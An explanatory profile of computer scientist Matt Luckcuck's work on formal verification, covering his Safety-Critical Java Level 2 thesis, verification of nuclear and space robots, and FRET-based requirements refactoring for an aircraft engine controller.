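# Matt Luckcuck: career and work in formal methods for autonomous systems

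## Formal methods and the York thesis on Safety-Critical Java

Matt Luckcuck is an Assistant Professor of Computer Science at the University of Nottingham in the United Kingdom. He works on formal verification, which uses mathematics to establish what software can and cannot do, and applies it to automated and autonomous systems. He has a doctorate from the University of York, where he did the research between 2012 and 2016. From January 2018 he worked full-time at the University of Liverpool, and later at the University of Manchester, on robots for nuclear sites and other hazardous places. In *Hazardous Hubs*, a blog post about his first year in the job, he recalls that he had not worked with robotics or autonomous systems before. His second postdoctoral post, at Maynooth University in Ireland, dealt with the requirements for an aircraft engine controller. In 2019 he co-founded the Workshop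 on Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems.

Luckcuck's York thesis is about the programming language Safety-Critical Java and does not cover robots. He later reused the thesis's main tools, the language CSP and the model checker FDR, in Varanus, his tool for checking robots while they run.

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for specifying software and reasoning about its behaviour. They start from a formal specification, a statement of what the system should do in a language exact enough to calculate with. For example, the English sentence "the arm must not move while the door is open" leaves unclear whether the arm may coast to a halt after the door opens, while a formal version has to specify whether it may.

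Model checking automatically explores every state of a model and either confirms a property or produces a run that breaks it. The usual obstacle is the number of states, since thirty independent on-off switches have over a billion combinations. Theorem proving derives the property by logical steps. It can handle infinitely many states, but has traditionally needed a lot of expert work. Runtime verification checks the events of an actual execution, live or from a log, against a specification, which serves as the oracle, or standard for acceptable behaviour. It covers only the runs that happen, but it examines the real program instead of a model. In his doctoral thesis, *Safety-Critical Java Level 2* (2016), Luckcuck describes Java tools for model checking and runtime verification. Java PathFinder is a model checker that executes a program along every possible path, while Java PathExplorer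 adds instructions to a compiled program so that it sends events to an observer.

### Processes, traces and deadlock

Communicating Sequential Processes, or CSP, describes a system as processes that perform events. An event is a named, indivisible happening. The prefix arrow puts an event in front of whatever follows it, so that start → P performs start and then behaves as P. Take a robot arm that lifts parts off a conveyor belt:

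ARM = start → pick → ready → ARM

BELT = start → ready → pick → BELT

The arm picks up a part and then signals that it is ready for another, but the belt's designer expected the signal first. Parallel composition, ARM ∥ BELT, runs the two processes together. Here they share all three events, and a shared event happens only when both processes can perform it. Both can perform start. After that, the arm can perform only pick and the belt only ready, so the system deadlocks and nothing further happens, even though neither process looks wrong on its own.

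Choice, written □, repairs the belt by allowing either order:

BELT2 = start → (ready → pick → BELT2 □ pick → ready → BELT2)

ARM ∥ BELT2 then runs for ever.

A trace is the sequence of events that a system has performed so far. The deadlocked system has only two traces, ⟨⟩ (the empty trace) and ⟨start⟩. Refinement compares a system's behaviour with a specification, for instance SPEC = start → pick → ready → SPEC. A system refines SPEC in the traces sense if traces(SYSTEM) ⊆ traces(SPEC). The deadlocked system passes this test because both of its traces are traces of SPEC. Stopping early does not add a forbidden trace. A stricter comparison uses failures, each of which pairs a trace with a set of events that the system can refuse after that trace. After ⟨start⟩, the deadlocked system can refuse pick but SPEC cannot, so the system does not refine SPEC in this stricter sense.

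FDR, the Failures-Divergences Refinement checker, makes these comparisons automatically. The "divergences" in its name are cases where a process performs internal steps forever without another visible event.

### Java for software that must be certified

Safety-Critical Java (SCJ) is a version of Java for programs that need certification, which is an authority's acceptance, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. SCJ targets Level A of the avionics standard DO-178C. Luckcuck explains in *A Formal Model for the SCJ Level 2 Paradigm* that Level A covers software whose failure would prevent continued safe flight and landing.

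Ordinary Java is attractive for such work because it has strict data types and a precise definition, and very many people know it. Its weakness is that programs can behave unpredictably. The garbage collector can hold up a program's threads (the strands that run at the same time) while it reclaims memory the program no longer uses. The Java virtual machine can wake a suspended thread for no reason. A thread that resumes gets no preference over newly arriving threads for the lock it gave up, and a thread that suspends while holding several locks releases only one of them. Luckcuck notes that workarounds for these problems can themselves cause deadlocks.

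An earlier extension, the Real-Time Specification for Java, gave programmers better control of memory and scheduling but is rather complex for safety-critical use. SCJ, developed by an international effort under The Open Group, borrows from that extension and imposes a fixed structure on programs. The top-level component, a safelet, starts a mission sequencer, which runs missions one after another. A mission is one function of the system together with the tasks that carry it out. It registers its tasks in an initialisation phase, runs them in an execution phase, and cleans up once they have all finished or one of them requests the mission's termination.

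Memory has the same hierarchy. Instead of using garbage collection, Safety-Critical Java gives each mission and each task its own memory region, and clears the whole region when the mission or the task's current run ends. Data that must last for the life of the program goes into "immortal" memory. A reference may point only to data in its own region or in one that lasts at least as long, so the data can't be cleared while the reference still exists.

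SCJ also has three compliance levels, each of which includes the features of the one below.

| Level | Tasks | Missions active at once | Processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Periodic tasks on a fixed cycle | One | One |
| 1 | Adds concurrent tasks that a method call or a delay can trigger | One | Several, with each task tied to one |
| 2 | Adds managed threads, nested mission sequencers and suspension | Several | Several, with tasks free to move |

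The levels limit the work of certification, because anyone assessing a Level 1 program can ignore everything peculiar to Level 2.

### When a program needs Level 2

The language standard defined exactly what a Level 2 program may contain, but gave no reason for choosing that level. Level 0 suits programs with a fixed cycle of work. Levels 1 and 2 are both concurrent and schedule tasks by fixed priorities, so scheduling is no basis for choosing between them. The standard also didn't specify how to verify programs, and nearly all the available tools dealt with Levels 0 and 1. When Luckcuck began, nobody had implemented Level 2.

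His supervisors, Ana Cavalcanti and Andy Wellings, co-wrote the two main papers from the thesis with him. *Safety-Critical Java* (Luckcuck, Wellings and Cavalcanti, 2016) discusses when Level 2 is useful. *A Formal Model of the Safety-Critical Java Level 2 Paradigm* (Luckcuck, Cavalcanti and Wellings, 2016) presents the mathematical model. One of the three sat on the expert group for the language.

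A nested mission sequencer runs as a task inside a mission, which allows several missions to be active at once. Luckcuck's example is a simplified aircraft controller with separate missions for take-off, cruise and landing. Some tasks, such as monitoring the flight sensors, have to continue throughout. At Level 2, the main mission runs these permanent tasks beside a nested sequencer that switches between the three phases of flight. A Level 1 programmer would have to copy the permanent tasks into every phase, and each change of phase would interrupt them. Luckcuck accepts that Level 1 can express such a program, so the advantages of nested sequencers are cleaner structure and uninterrupted operation. The same is true of his second example, a train control system that engineers assemble from independently developed subsystems for navigation, communications, speed control and time.

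The argument for managed threads is stronger. A managed thread starts immediately and runs until it has finished, and at Level 2 it can suspend itself. This is useful when a producer writes data into a buffer of limited size and a consumer reads from it, because the producer must wait while the buffer is full and the consumer while it is empty. Level 1 has no suspension, and its call-triggered tasks cannot replace it because SCJ keeps no queue of outstanding triggers and the data may arrive in bursts. Suspension also allows a managed thread to wait until an astronaut presses a button and then control a thruster's valves at regular intervals.

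### The Circus model and its translator

Luckcuck wrote the model in Circus, which combines CSP with Z, a notation that describes data using sets and logic. A Circus process has a state, written in Z, and actions, which use CSP to describe how it interacts with other processes. Only that process can access its state. This suits Java, whose objects also combine data with the methods that act on it. Researchers on the University of York's hiJaC project had already modelled SCJ's memory rules and Level 1 programs in Circus. Luckcuck started from the Level 1 model, which had about 700 lines, and his final model had 3,366.

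He divided the model into two parts. The framework model, which he wrote once, captures the behaviour that all Level 2 programs share. The application model captures a single program, so a new one has to be made for each program. A mission, for example, becomes two cooperating processes, one in each part, and a method call usually becomes two events, one for the call and one for the return.

When the buffer program's mission starts, the framework process performs the event initializeCall and the application process takes over. The application process performs register twice, once for the producer and once for the consumer, and returns control with initializeRet. The framework process then starts both threads. If a program tries to register the same task twice, which the standard forbids, the framework process performs the event throw and becomes Chaos, a process that diverges immediately.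 A check for divergence therefore also catches this misuse.

Producing the application model takes three phases. The analysis phase identifies each class as a safelet, a sequencer, a mission, a task or an ordinary object. The build phase works down the program's hierarchy and translates each method statement by statement. For example, a loop becomes a process that repeats while the loop's condition holds. The last phase inserts the results into templates. Luckcuck automated all three phases in TightRope, a prototype of about 12,500 lines of code. It translated each of his twelve example programs in under three seconds, without the annotations that the Level 1 translator required.

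### What the checks found

No model checker for Circus existed, so Luckcuck had to translate the models again, by hand, into the form of CSP that FDR reads. CSP lacks Circus-style variables, so he replaced them with extra processes that had events for reading and writing, which greatly increased the number of states. In a 2018 talk, *Using Circus to Verify Safety-Critical Java Level 2 Programs*, he gave the example of a process that keeps a set of numbers between 0 and 20. Such a set has 2²¹ possible values, about two million, and FDR took over two hours to compile the process. Tom Gibson-Robinson, FDR's maintainer at Oxford, helped him rebuild such structures from many small processes, which cut the compilation time to a hundredth of a second.

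FDR could then check the examples for deadlock and divergence. The deadlock check on the buffer program covered 310 states and took 1.4 seconds. A program with three nested sequencers, each running a mission with one periodic task, had 898,584 states and took about eight seconds. The aircraft controller, which had 23 classes, took about 80 seconds, and only after Luckcuck had modified its model to reduce the number of states. He also stepped through the models to compare them with the language standard and running programs.

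Some early deadlocks were faults in the model. In one example, a managed thread finished by itself, and its mission then waited forever to signal it to terminate. Other faults lay in SCJ. Luckcuck remarked in the talk that "No one had thought hard enough about Level 2". A draft of the standard allowed any task to terminate any mission sequencer, anywhere in the hierarchy. With several missions active, a task could trigger the shutdown of a sequencer far above it, and the shutdown would pass down the hierarchy until it reached the task that had triggered it. Luckcuck and his supervisors proposed that a mission, on finishing, should signal only its own sequencer whether to continue. In FDR, the framework model had 4,539,021 states with the old rule and 249,869 with the new one, a reduction of 94.5%. State counts depend on how the modeller encodes the system, but the drop is far too large to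 be explained by encoding alone. Version 0.96 of the standard adopted the change, although subsystems that once shut down in parallel may now have to wait for one another.

The investigation of Level 2's uses exposed a second fault: a thread suspended when its mission began to terminate might never wake, leaving the mission waiting indefinitely. The standard adopted part of the proposed remedy by adding a method that the system calls on every task during termination. Programmers can use this method to wake suspended threads, but if they forget, the mission might still never terminate.

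Luckcuck acknowledges the technique's limits. The model leaves out scheduling, so FDR checks orders of events that a real scheduler might never allow and can report a deadlock that would not occur, which errs on the safe side. The model also leaves out memory, so it cannot show that a program obeys SCJ's rules on references. It represents missed deadlines, but he left the checks for them to future work. Programmers must rewrite some Java statements before TightRope can accept them. Luckcuck defined the core of the translation as 43 functions in Z but did not prove that the translation preserves a program's meaning.

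The hand translation into CSP is a further weak point. To limit the number of states, Luckcuck made a mission's tasks terminate in a fixed order, although the Circus model allows any order, so FDR cannot find faults that occur only in other orders. The twelve examples were also small programs that he chose to exercise the language's features, and the largest, the aircraft controller, was already near the limit of what the method could handle.

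## Robots in hazardous places: Liverpool and Manchester

In his next job, Luckcuck met robots that other people had already built, often without formal verification in mind.

Luckcuck worked at the Robotics and AI in Nuclear (RAIN) Hub, one of several publicly funded British research hubs for robots in hazardous environments. He also worked with two of the others, FAIR-SPACE for space and ORCA for offshore structures. He was in computer scientist Michael Fisher's research group, first at Liverpool and later at Manchester.

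Marie Farrell became Luckcuck's main co-author there. Louise Dennis had co-developed Gwendolen, a language for programming decision-making software, as well as a model checker for it. The group used both repeatedly. Clare Dixon, a co-author of the group's survey, had earlier helped to verify a robotic home assistant. Rafael Cardoso joined in 2018 and was first author of two papers on verifying rovers. He also started a team that won the Multi-Agent Programming Contest, and Luckcuck later modelled the protocol that the team's programs used to build a shared map. In *Hubs Round-Up*, a blog post from the time he left the job, Luckcuck says that friendships and collaborations made much, if not all, of his work there possible.

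### The field in 2018

Luckcuck had to learn about robotics by reading, and he and Farrell turned that reading into a survey. Luckcuck recalls that the idea was mostly Farrell's. A journal at first rejected the manuscript for plagiarism, but most of the flagged passages were text such as a co-author's name, acronyms and the journal's own copyright notice. The survey appeared in *ACM Computing Surveys* in 2019.

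In *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2019), Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues asked what makes robots hard to specify and verify, which formal methods researchers were using, and where those methods fell short. They searched Google Scholar on 21 May 2018 and looked through the first five pages of results. They examined 156 papers and judged 63, all from 2007 or later, to be in scope.

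They sorted the challenges into external ones, which any robot faces, and internal ones, which depend on its design. The external challenges are to model the robot's surroundings, which many researchers had ignored or assumed to be unchanging and known in advance, and to produce evidence that will satisfy a regulator or the public. The internal challenges come from software agents that make decisions, groups of robots, and robots that reconfigure themselves. Groups can fail in unexpected ways. In one study of a robot swarm, a robot in which only the wheels had failed did more harm than one that had failed completely, because it anchored the rest of the swarm in place.

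Most of the papers described the robot as a set of states with transitions between them (33 of 56 system descriptions). Most expressed the properties to be checked in temporal logic (27 of 41), which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. This combination suits model checking, which the survey counted 32 times, against three each for theorem proving and runtime monitoring. Eight papers integrated several methods. The authors suggest that model checking was popular because it is automatic and easy to explain to people outside the field. A short companion paper, *A Summary of Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019), attributes the scarcity of theorem proving to the expert knowledge it required.

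The survey found that robot developers resisted formal methods, which they saw as a complicated extra step that added nothing to the product. Models made for one tool seldom worked in another, and developers had little guidance on which method to choose. Few researchers produced runnable code from their specifications, and those who did often left it unclear how the code related to the original model. Researchers also rarely shared their models, code or realistic case studies.

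These counts show what researchers published, not what worked. They also depend on one search engine's ranking. The authors acknowledged this and partly compensated by following up references from the 63 papers, but they left the extra papers out of the main analysis.

### Several methods for one robot

While the survey was still in progress, Farrell, Luckcuck and Fisher drew on it in *Robotics and Integrated Formal Methods* (2018) to argue that robotics needs integrated formal methods, which combine several techniques. A robot may contain a component that learns, another that interprets camera images and a third that decides what to do. Statistical analysis suits the learning component, testing suits the vision component, and model checking suits the decision-maker, so a single method will leave part of the robot unchecked. Farrell's talk on the paper won the conference's award for best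 presentation.

The paper cited earlier work to support combining formal methods. Researchers who compared four formal languages for describing robot swarms had found none of them sufficient alone. Others had verified a driverless car joining and leaving a convoy, using one model checker for its decisions and another for its timing. Each example was tailored to a specific case, however, so none showed a general way to combine methods. The paper also conceded that integration makes verification more complex and that somebody must check the integrated model itself. It proposed beginning with the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used framework in which a robot's software consists of separate programs, called nodes, that exchange messages.

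Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues (2020), in *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover*, tried the idea on a ROS simulation of NASA's Mars rover. Staff on Earth make most of the real rover's decisions, although a message takes 4 to 24 minutes to travel between the planets. The researchers gave the simulated rover a Gwendolen agent that decides for itself where to go. The rover patrols a set of waypoints, skips any with high radiation, and should not open its mast or arm in strong wind.

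They verified the agent with Agent Java PathFinder, an extension of the Java PathFinder model checker. One property was

□(move_to_waypoint(A) → ◇ believes(at(A)))

where □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually". Whenever the agent sets out for waypoint A, it will eventually believe that it is there. The property concerns the agent's belief, and a rover with a faulty sensor could hold that belief while standing somewhere else.

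Other parts of the system therefore needed other tools. The researchers used Dafny, a program verifier that uses an automated theorem prover, to prove that the agent takes no action until the wheels, arm and mast are ready. They modelled the messages between nodes in CSP and used FDR to check, for example, that every command to the arm eventually gets a result. Runtime monitors then checked whether the simulated environment matched the assumptions in the Dafny model.

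The study showed that four techniques can work on one robot, with the formal models guiding the choice of what to monitor. It used a known map and assumed the battery was sufficient. It produced four separate sets of results and left linking them to future work.

### Contracts between components

The group had been working on that link since 2018, when reviewers rejected its first paper on the subject. Luckcuck writes in *Hubs Round-Up* that the work was hard to publish partly because it began as a side project in a crowded field. A full paper also had to explain the approach, its rules, a case study and every formal language involved, and when the group cut material to meet page limits, reviewers noticed its absence. The group published the work in pieces instead.

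Cardoso, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Compositional Verification for Modular Robotic Systems*, give each component a contract in first-order logic, the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists". They chose it because many engineers already know it. A contract consists of an assumption A about the component's input i and a guarantee G about its output o:

A(i) ⇒ ◇G(o)

If the assumption holds, the guarantee will eventually hold. Two components in sequence fit together under four conditions:

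1. A₁(i₁) ⇒ ◇G₁(o₁): the first component obeys its contract.
2. A₂(i₂) ⇒ ◇G₂(o₂): the second component obeys its contract.
3. o₁ = i₂: the first component's output is the second one's input.
4. G₁(o₁) ⇒ A₂(i₂): the first component's guarantee implies the second one's assumption.

It follows that A₁(i₁) ⇒ ◇G₂(o₂), which means that if the first component's input satisfies its assumption, the second component's output eventually satisfies its guarantee. Further rules cover components whose outputs branch or whose inputs come from several places.

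In *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022), Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues apply the method to a simulated rover that inspects 12 waypoints in a nuclear waste store. They were still revising this fuller account in August 2026. The radiation sensor's assumption is that its reading r is not negative. Its guarantee is that, when the agent orders an inspection, it reports green if r < 120, orange if 120 ≤ r < 250 and red if r ≥ 250. The agent's assumption is that the status it receives is red, orange or green. The three ranges cover every reading from zero upwards, so the sensor's guarantee implies the agent's assumption.

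The navigation software has its own contract that feeds into the agent. Together, the three contracts imply a property of the whole system: if the rover has a single position estimate and r ≥ 0, the agent's guarantees will eventually hold. One of those guarantees is that the rover heads for the exit when the status is orange or red. If a designer later allowed the sensor to report a fourth status, "fault", the implication would fail, and the designer would learn of the gap before running the robot.

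The rules can show that contracts are compatible, but not that they express what people want. The written requirements for this rover treat only red as a high level of radiation, yet the agent's contract also ends the mission at orange, which is more cautious but departs from the requirements. The word "eventually" is also weak, since a rover that takes an hour to react to radiation still satisfies its contract. The authors suggest that developers could replace it with real-time limits later. For now, people apply the rules by hand, and the rules exclude circular dependencies between contracts.

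The larger integration problem lies in the first two conditions, which require each component to obey its contract. Engineers may establish this by any method they like, and no formal link connects their results to the logical formulas. The navigation contract, for example, concerns whether the rover has arrived at a point. The authors tested this in 47 simulated runs, in which the rover stopped on average 21.4 cm from its goal. They accepted the result because they had configured the navigation software with a tolerance of 25 cm along each axis. But the worst run ended 43 cm away, which exceeds even the diagonal of that tolerance, about 35 cm. The tests therefore support the contract only for a typical run, while the derivation for the whole rover treats the contract as true.

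As a safeguard, Luckcuck wrote Vanda, a tool that turns the guarantees into runtime monitors. It does not monitor the assumptions, so if a guarantee fails because the surroundings were not as expected, the monitor reports the failure but cannot distinguish it from a software fault.

The group also looked for a way to express confidence in a robot whose parts had been checked in different ways. In *Modular Verification of Autonomous Space Robotics* (2019), Farrell, Cardoso and colleagues marked whether testing, simulation and formal methods could be applied to each of a rover's four components. Nine of the twelve combinations were possible, which gave a confidence of 75%. The figure counts applicable methods without including their results, so it is weak evidence of the rover's safety. The 2020 paper kept the table of methods but gave no percentage.

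### Five recipes for verification

Luckcuck felt that advocates of formal methods often promised to solve every problem if developers changed their process from the start. When someone asked what he could verify about an existing robot, explaining how to redevelop it seemed to him "a bit petulant". *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2021) instead offers five recipes drawn from the survey and his experience at RAIN.

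| Recipe | What it checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Verifying executive decisions | Whether the decision-making software always follows given rules | Model checking a pilotless aircraft's agent against the UK's Rules of the Air |
| 2. Controlling machine learning | Whether a learned component's output stays within safe limits, which a "governor" enforces | A car slows down if its classifier cannot settle between "pedestrian" and "bicycle" |
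| 3. Verifying and enforcing safety claims | Whether the running system obeys the claims in its safety documents | A laser cutter switches on only when it points at a safe cutting zone |
| 4. Verifying tasks and missions | Whether a mission is sound, for instance whether each task leaves the conditions that the next one needs | Building a mission from a catalogue of patterns, each with a definition in temporal logic |
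| 5. Logical barriers | Whether the system avoids places or decisions that are open to it but forbidden | Software stops a robot arm before it reaches the physical barrier around it |

The third recipe suits existing robots best, because a monitor can read a robot's messages or logs without changing its decision-making. The first recipe needs decision-making software with explicit rules, so it doesn't work for a robot controlled by a neural network. To use a governor, the robot's architecture must let it block the learned component's output, and a monitor that enforces a barrier must be able to override the robot. In its own case studies, the group added an agent to both the simulated Curiosity rover and the nuclear rover, and rewrote the Curiosity rover's control interface. Luckcuck's case is therefore stronger for observing a finished robot than for controlling it or proving its decisions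 correct.

One objection is that specifications take too much effort to write. Luckcuck agrees that writing them is the bottleneck in most formal methods. He answers that developers can limit formalisation to the most critical components, and can use one specification to clarify the design, verify it and then monitor the finished system. This spreads the effort over several tasks, but he gives no figures for how much time it saves. Even experts find it difficult to write a correct specification. In the 2019 paper by Farrell and colleagues, the contract for a rover's agent requires the chosen plan to be shorter than every other plan, which is impossible if two plans tie for shortest.

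Another objection is that a model may not match reality, a problem that roboticists call the reality gap. Luckcuck cites a study in which a crude simulation reproduced all but one of the 33 bugs that had occurred in a robot's field test. That result is encouraging, but it concerns simulation, and the survey had said only that crude formal models might "perhaps" do as well. Runtime verification is his better answer, because it can test a model's assumptions while the robot is working. However, it uses memory and processing time and could delay the robot, and a monitor that reads a faulty sensor can be wrong in the same way as the robot. Luckcuck calls formal methods "by no means, a panacea" and recommends them alongside testing and simulation.

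### The nuclear regulator and a new workshop

Robots on British nuclear sites must also satisfy the Office for Nuclear Regulation. With Fisher, Luckcuck organised a series of workshops on how to certify them. The first had taken place by January 2019, and they planned the second for that April. The workshops brought together academics who knew about verification, people from the industry who knew what work the robots would do, and representatives of the regulator. The participants were to identify tasks in which robots could help, techniques for verifying those robots, and ways of presenting the results so that the regulator could certify the robots. Presentation mattered because, as Luckcuck and colleagues had observed in the survey, regulators care more about the evidence of safety than about the method that produced it. Dennis later joined the collaboration, which also led to published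 guidance, *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems*.

Meanwhile, Farrell had run a workshop at the University of Warwick with security researchers and members of the British space industry. She and Luckcuck described both strands of work in "Regulating Safety and Security in Autonomous Robotic Systems", an article for the newsletter of the British Computer Society's formal methods group. Luckcuck valued the article as a way to tell other specialists about the discussions and to practise writing in a less academic style.

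The survey had also given him and Farrell the impression that researchers in formal methods and in autonomous systems were separate communities, so they founded the Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems workshop to bring them together. It first ran in Porto in 2019, as part of the Formal Methods conference. The conference they had chosen for 2020 dropped its workshops because of the pandemic, so they ran the second edition independently and online. The second edition's proceedings include the group's paper on first-order-logic contracts.

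## Aircraft engine requirements at Maynooth

The robots at Liverpool and Manchester already existed when Luckcuck began to verify them, but his next project started without a design. In *VALU3S Round Up*, he recalls that he had only requirements, test cases and descriptions of the system at first, and that a design diagram came later. This let him follow the advice he had often given others, to start formalising a system from its requirements.

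Luckcuck was a Post-Doctoral Researcher at Maynooth, according to the university's staff profile, *Matthew Luckcuck*. His own account of the job gives no start or end date, but he was working on the project by 25 August 2021, the date of a technical note, and a July 2022 paper still lists Maynooth as his affiliation. He belonged to a research group led by Rosemary Monahan. The other two members of the four-person project team were Marie Farrell, also a postdoctoral researcher, and Oisín Sheridan, who later did his doctorate on part of the work.

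VALU3S (Verification and Validation of Automated Systems' Safety and Security) was a large EU project that brought together universities and companies. The Maynooth team worked on the software controller for a civilian aircraft engine. Luckcuck says he usually adds the word "civilian" because the project was about as close as he wanted to come to military funding. The industrial partner was United Technologies Research Center in Ireland, which appears as Collins Aerospace in later papers.

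The controller manages the engine's thrust and keeps pressures and speeds within safe limits. It must do this even when a sensor fails, part of the engine drifts from its normal values, or the outside air pressure changes abruptly. It must also detect engine surge or stall and change mode to prevent it.

### From English to temporal logic

The partner supplied 14 requirements in English and 20 test cases. The first requirement begins "Under sensor faults, while tracking pilot commands, control objectives shall be satisfied" and gives three examples of control objectives: settling time (how long the thrust takes to settle at a new value), overshoot (how far it first goes past that value) and steady-state error (the difference that remains afterwards).

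The team wrote the requirements in FRET, NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool. Its input language, FRETISH, is a restricted form of English with a fixed order of fields. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2021), in *FRETting about Requirements*, translated the first requirement as:

if (sensorfaults & trackingPilotCommands) Controller shall satisfy (controlObjectives)

| Field | Purpose | In this requirement |
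|---|---|---|
| Scope | The operating mode in which the requirement applies | Empty, so it applies in every mode |
| Condition | What triggers the requirement | Sensor faults while tracking pilot commands |
| Component | The part of the system that must comply | Controller |
| Shall | Marks the sentence as a requirement | Shall |
| Timing | When the response must happen | Empty, which FRET treats as "eventually" |
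| Response | What must be true | The control objectives |

FRET translates each such sentence into temporal logic automatically. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2021), in *A Methodology for Developing a Verifiable Aircraft Engine Controller from Formal Requirements*, give a version that looks back over the run so far. With C for the condition and O for the control objectives, it is:

H(¬C) ∨ ¬SI(C ∧ (pre(¬C) ∨ FTP), ¬O)

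H means "at every step so far", pre refers to the previous step, and FTP is the first step of the run, so C ∧ (pre(¬C) ∨ FTP) marks a step at which the condition becomes true. SI ("since inclusive") means that its second part has been true at every step since its first part occurred. The whole formula is true if the condition has never held, or if the controller has met its objectives at least once since the condition last became true.

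"At least once" is weak, because an engine that met its limits for a moment and then exceeded them would still comply. This is not apparent from the English sentence. FRET also draws a diagram of when each requirement applies, which helped the team and the engineers notice such consequences.

### What the engineers clarified

The translation also showed how much the English left undefined, since "sensor faults" had become a single true-or-false variable. The team met the partner's scientists for an hour each month over ten months to fill in the detail. The scientists reviewed the FRETISH versions, and the team learned that it had misunderstood some of the original text. The team used the scientists' answers to write 28 detailed "child" requirements, each linked to one of the 14 originals, bringing the total to 42.

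A sensor fault was defined as a reading more than a margin R from its nominal value, or no reading at all. The three control objectives that the English requirements introduced with "e.g." turned out to be the only ones that mattered. "Tracking pilot commands" meant that the pilot's input called for a thrust of V2 while the engine was still at V1. The test cases had used four symbols for these two values.

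The English requirements also left out a condition. Most of them apply only once the gap between a reference value and the observed value exceeds one bound, and they stop applying when it falls below another. In their final form, all 28 child requirements have an "until" clause, which is stricter than "eventually" because the response must hold throughout the interval. For the mode-switching requirements, the partner wanted to distinguish changes caused by the pilot from those with an external cause, although the controller must switch in both cases.

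The partner called the FRETISH requirements "much more clear" than the English and found FRET easy to use. But its scientists already knew other formal tools, so their opinion is weak evidence of how other engineers would manage. FRETISH has no way to write "for all", so the team wrote sensorValue(S) and relied on the convention that S stood for each of the engine's four sensors. As far as the team knew, theirs was the first published study of FRET by people who had not developed it.

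### From requirements to verification

The team planned two routes from the requirements to verification. In the first, FRET turns each requirement into a contract, which engineers attach to a design in Simulink, a widely used tool for drawing and simulating control systems. The Kind2 model checker then tests whether the design satisfies the contract. In the second, people build a model by hand in another formal language, guided by the requirements. That language may be able to express properties that the first route cannot check. This continued the argument for integrated formal methods that Luckcuck and Farrell had made at Liverpool. A check on either route can fail because the design or the requirement is wrong, so the method allows a return to the requirements.

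Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2025) report in *Adventures in FRET and Specification* that they struggled with the first route, both in producing the contracts and in attaching them to the engine's Simulink model, apparently because the model, which came directly from industry, was so large. For the second route, the *VeRFoR* page on the VALU3S project's website describes a model of the controller in Event-B, a language that represents a system as events that change its state. Event-B's tools support theorem proving and model checking. The two 2021 papers present the requirements and the method, but no verified controller.

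### One definition in eight places

The 42 requirements were hard to maintain because they repeated one another. In *Towards Refactoring FRETish Requirements*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2022) found seven recurring phrases, which they called fragments, in the 14 original requirements. The full definition of a sensor fault appeared in 8 of the 28 child requirements. When that definition changed during the discussions, the team had to make the same edit in all eight.

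Luckcuck was reminded of refactoring, which he had learned about in the final year of his first degree. Programmers refactor code when they reorganise it without changing what it does, for example by moving repeated lines into one reusable method. Other researchers had already adapted five refactorings to requirements in ordinary language. Luckcuck, Farrell and Sheridan (2022), in *Why just FRET when you can Refactor?*, adapted four of them to FRETISH. The most useful for the engine was Extract Requirement, which moves a repeated definition into a new requirement and leaves its name behind. In simplified notation, one of the eight requirements began as:

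R1.1: if (reading > nominal + R, or reading < nominal − R, or no reading) and tracking pilot commands, Controller shall satisfy settling time ≤ maximum

Extraction produces two requirements:

SENSOR_FAULTS: if (reading > nominal + R, or reading < nominal − R, or no reading), Controller shall satisfy SensorFaults

R1.1: if SENSOR_FAULTS and tracking pilot commands, Controller shall satisfy settling time ≤ maximum

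Changing the margin R now means editing one requirement instead of eight. Luckcuck did the same by hand for the other six fragments and for the conditions that start and stop each child requirement, which reduced 132 definitions to 9. The control objectives were harder to extract because three child requirements each held part of the definition. Once he had combined the parts, the three requirements were identical, so he could delete two. Across the whole set he removed 12 duplicates and added 9 new requirements, so the total fell only from 42 to 39, and the main gain was in maintenance.

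### Mu-FRET and the test for equal meaning

FRET gives every requirement a formula, so a program can test whether refactoring has changed its meaning, which is hardly possible with requirements in English. Luckcuck and colleagues first did this with Spot, a software library that compares temporal logic formulas, after replacing the arithmetic in the requirements with true-or-false variables. Of the 30 requirements they compared with the originals, 24 were equivalent and six had become stronger. R1.1, for instance, had limited only the settling time but now covered all three control objectives. The three original child requirements together had already covered the same things, so refactoring added nothing new to the set as a whole, though the team reached this conclusion by reasoning rather than from the comparison.

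Luckcuck then automated Extract Requirement in a modified version of FRET called Mu-FRET. The name refers to Maynooth University and, as a joke about how little he was adding, to the prefix for a millionth. The user selects the part to extract, and Mu-FRET creates the new requirement and inserts its name into the old one. The model checker NuSMV then compares the original formula with the rewritten and extracted requirements combined.

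The check needs both the rewritten R1.1 and the extracted requirement because FRET treats SENSOR_FAULTS as an ordinary variable. On its own, the rewritten R1.1 would allow a run that the original forbids, in which a reading is far from nominal, SENSOR_FAULTS stays false and the controller misses its objective. The extracted requirement rules out that run by making SENSOR_FAULTS true whenever the reading is out of range. Mu-FRET carries out the extraction only if the check succeeds.

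Extract Requirement was the only refactoring in the first version of Mu-FRET. Sheridan reports in *Refactoring in Requirements Engineering* that by April 2025 the tool also had Inline Requirement, which merges an extracted requirement back into those that use it, and Rename Requirement, which updates every reference to a name. Sheridan was still working on Move Definition, which transfers part of one requirement to another, and only Extract Requirement had the NuSMV check. Luckcuck, Sheridan, Farrell and Monahan published a catalogue of refactorings in the journal paper *Mu-FRET* (2026) and tried them on large sets of requirements from fields that included aerospace and medical devices.

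### Equivalent to a wrong requirement

NuSMV compares the refactored version of a requirement with the original, so it cannot detect a mistake carried over from the original. The engine requirements may contain such a mistake. One of the partner's test cases for sensor faults describes a sensor that deviates by *at most* R% from its nominal value, whereas the FRETISH condition is true only when the reading deviates by *more than* R. A controller that missed its objectives during small deviations would satisfy the formal requirement but fail the test case. The partner reviewed the formal version, so the error may lie in the test case. In either case, refactoring preserves the mismatch, but it leaves only one definition to inspect and correct.

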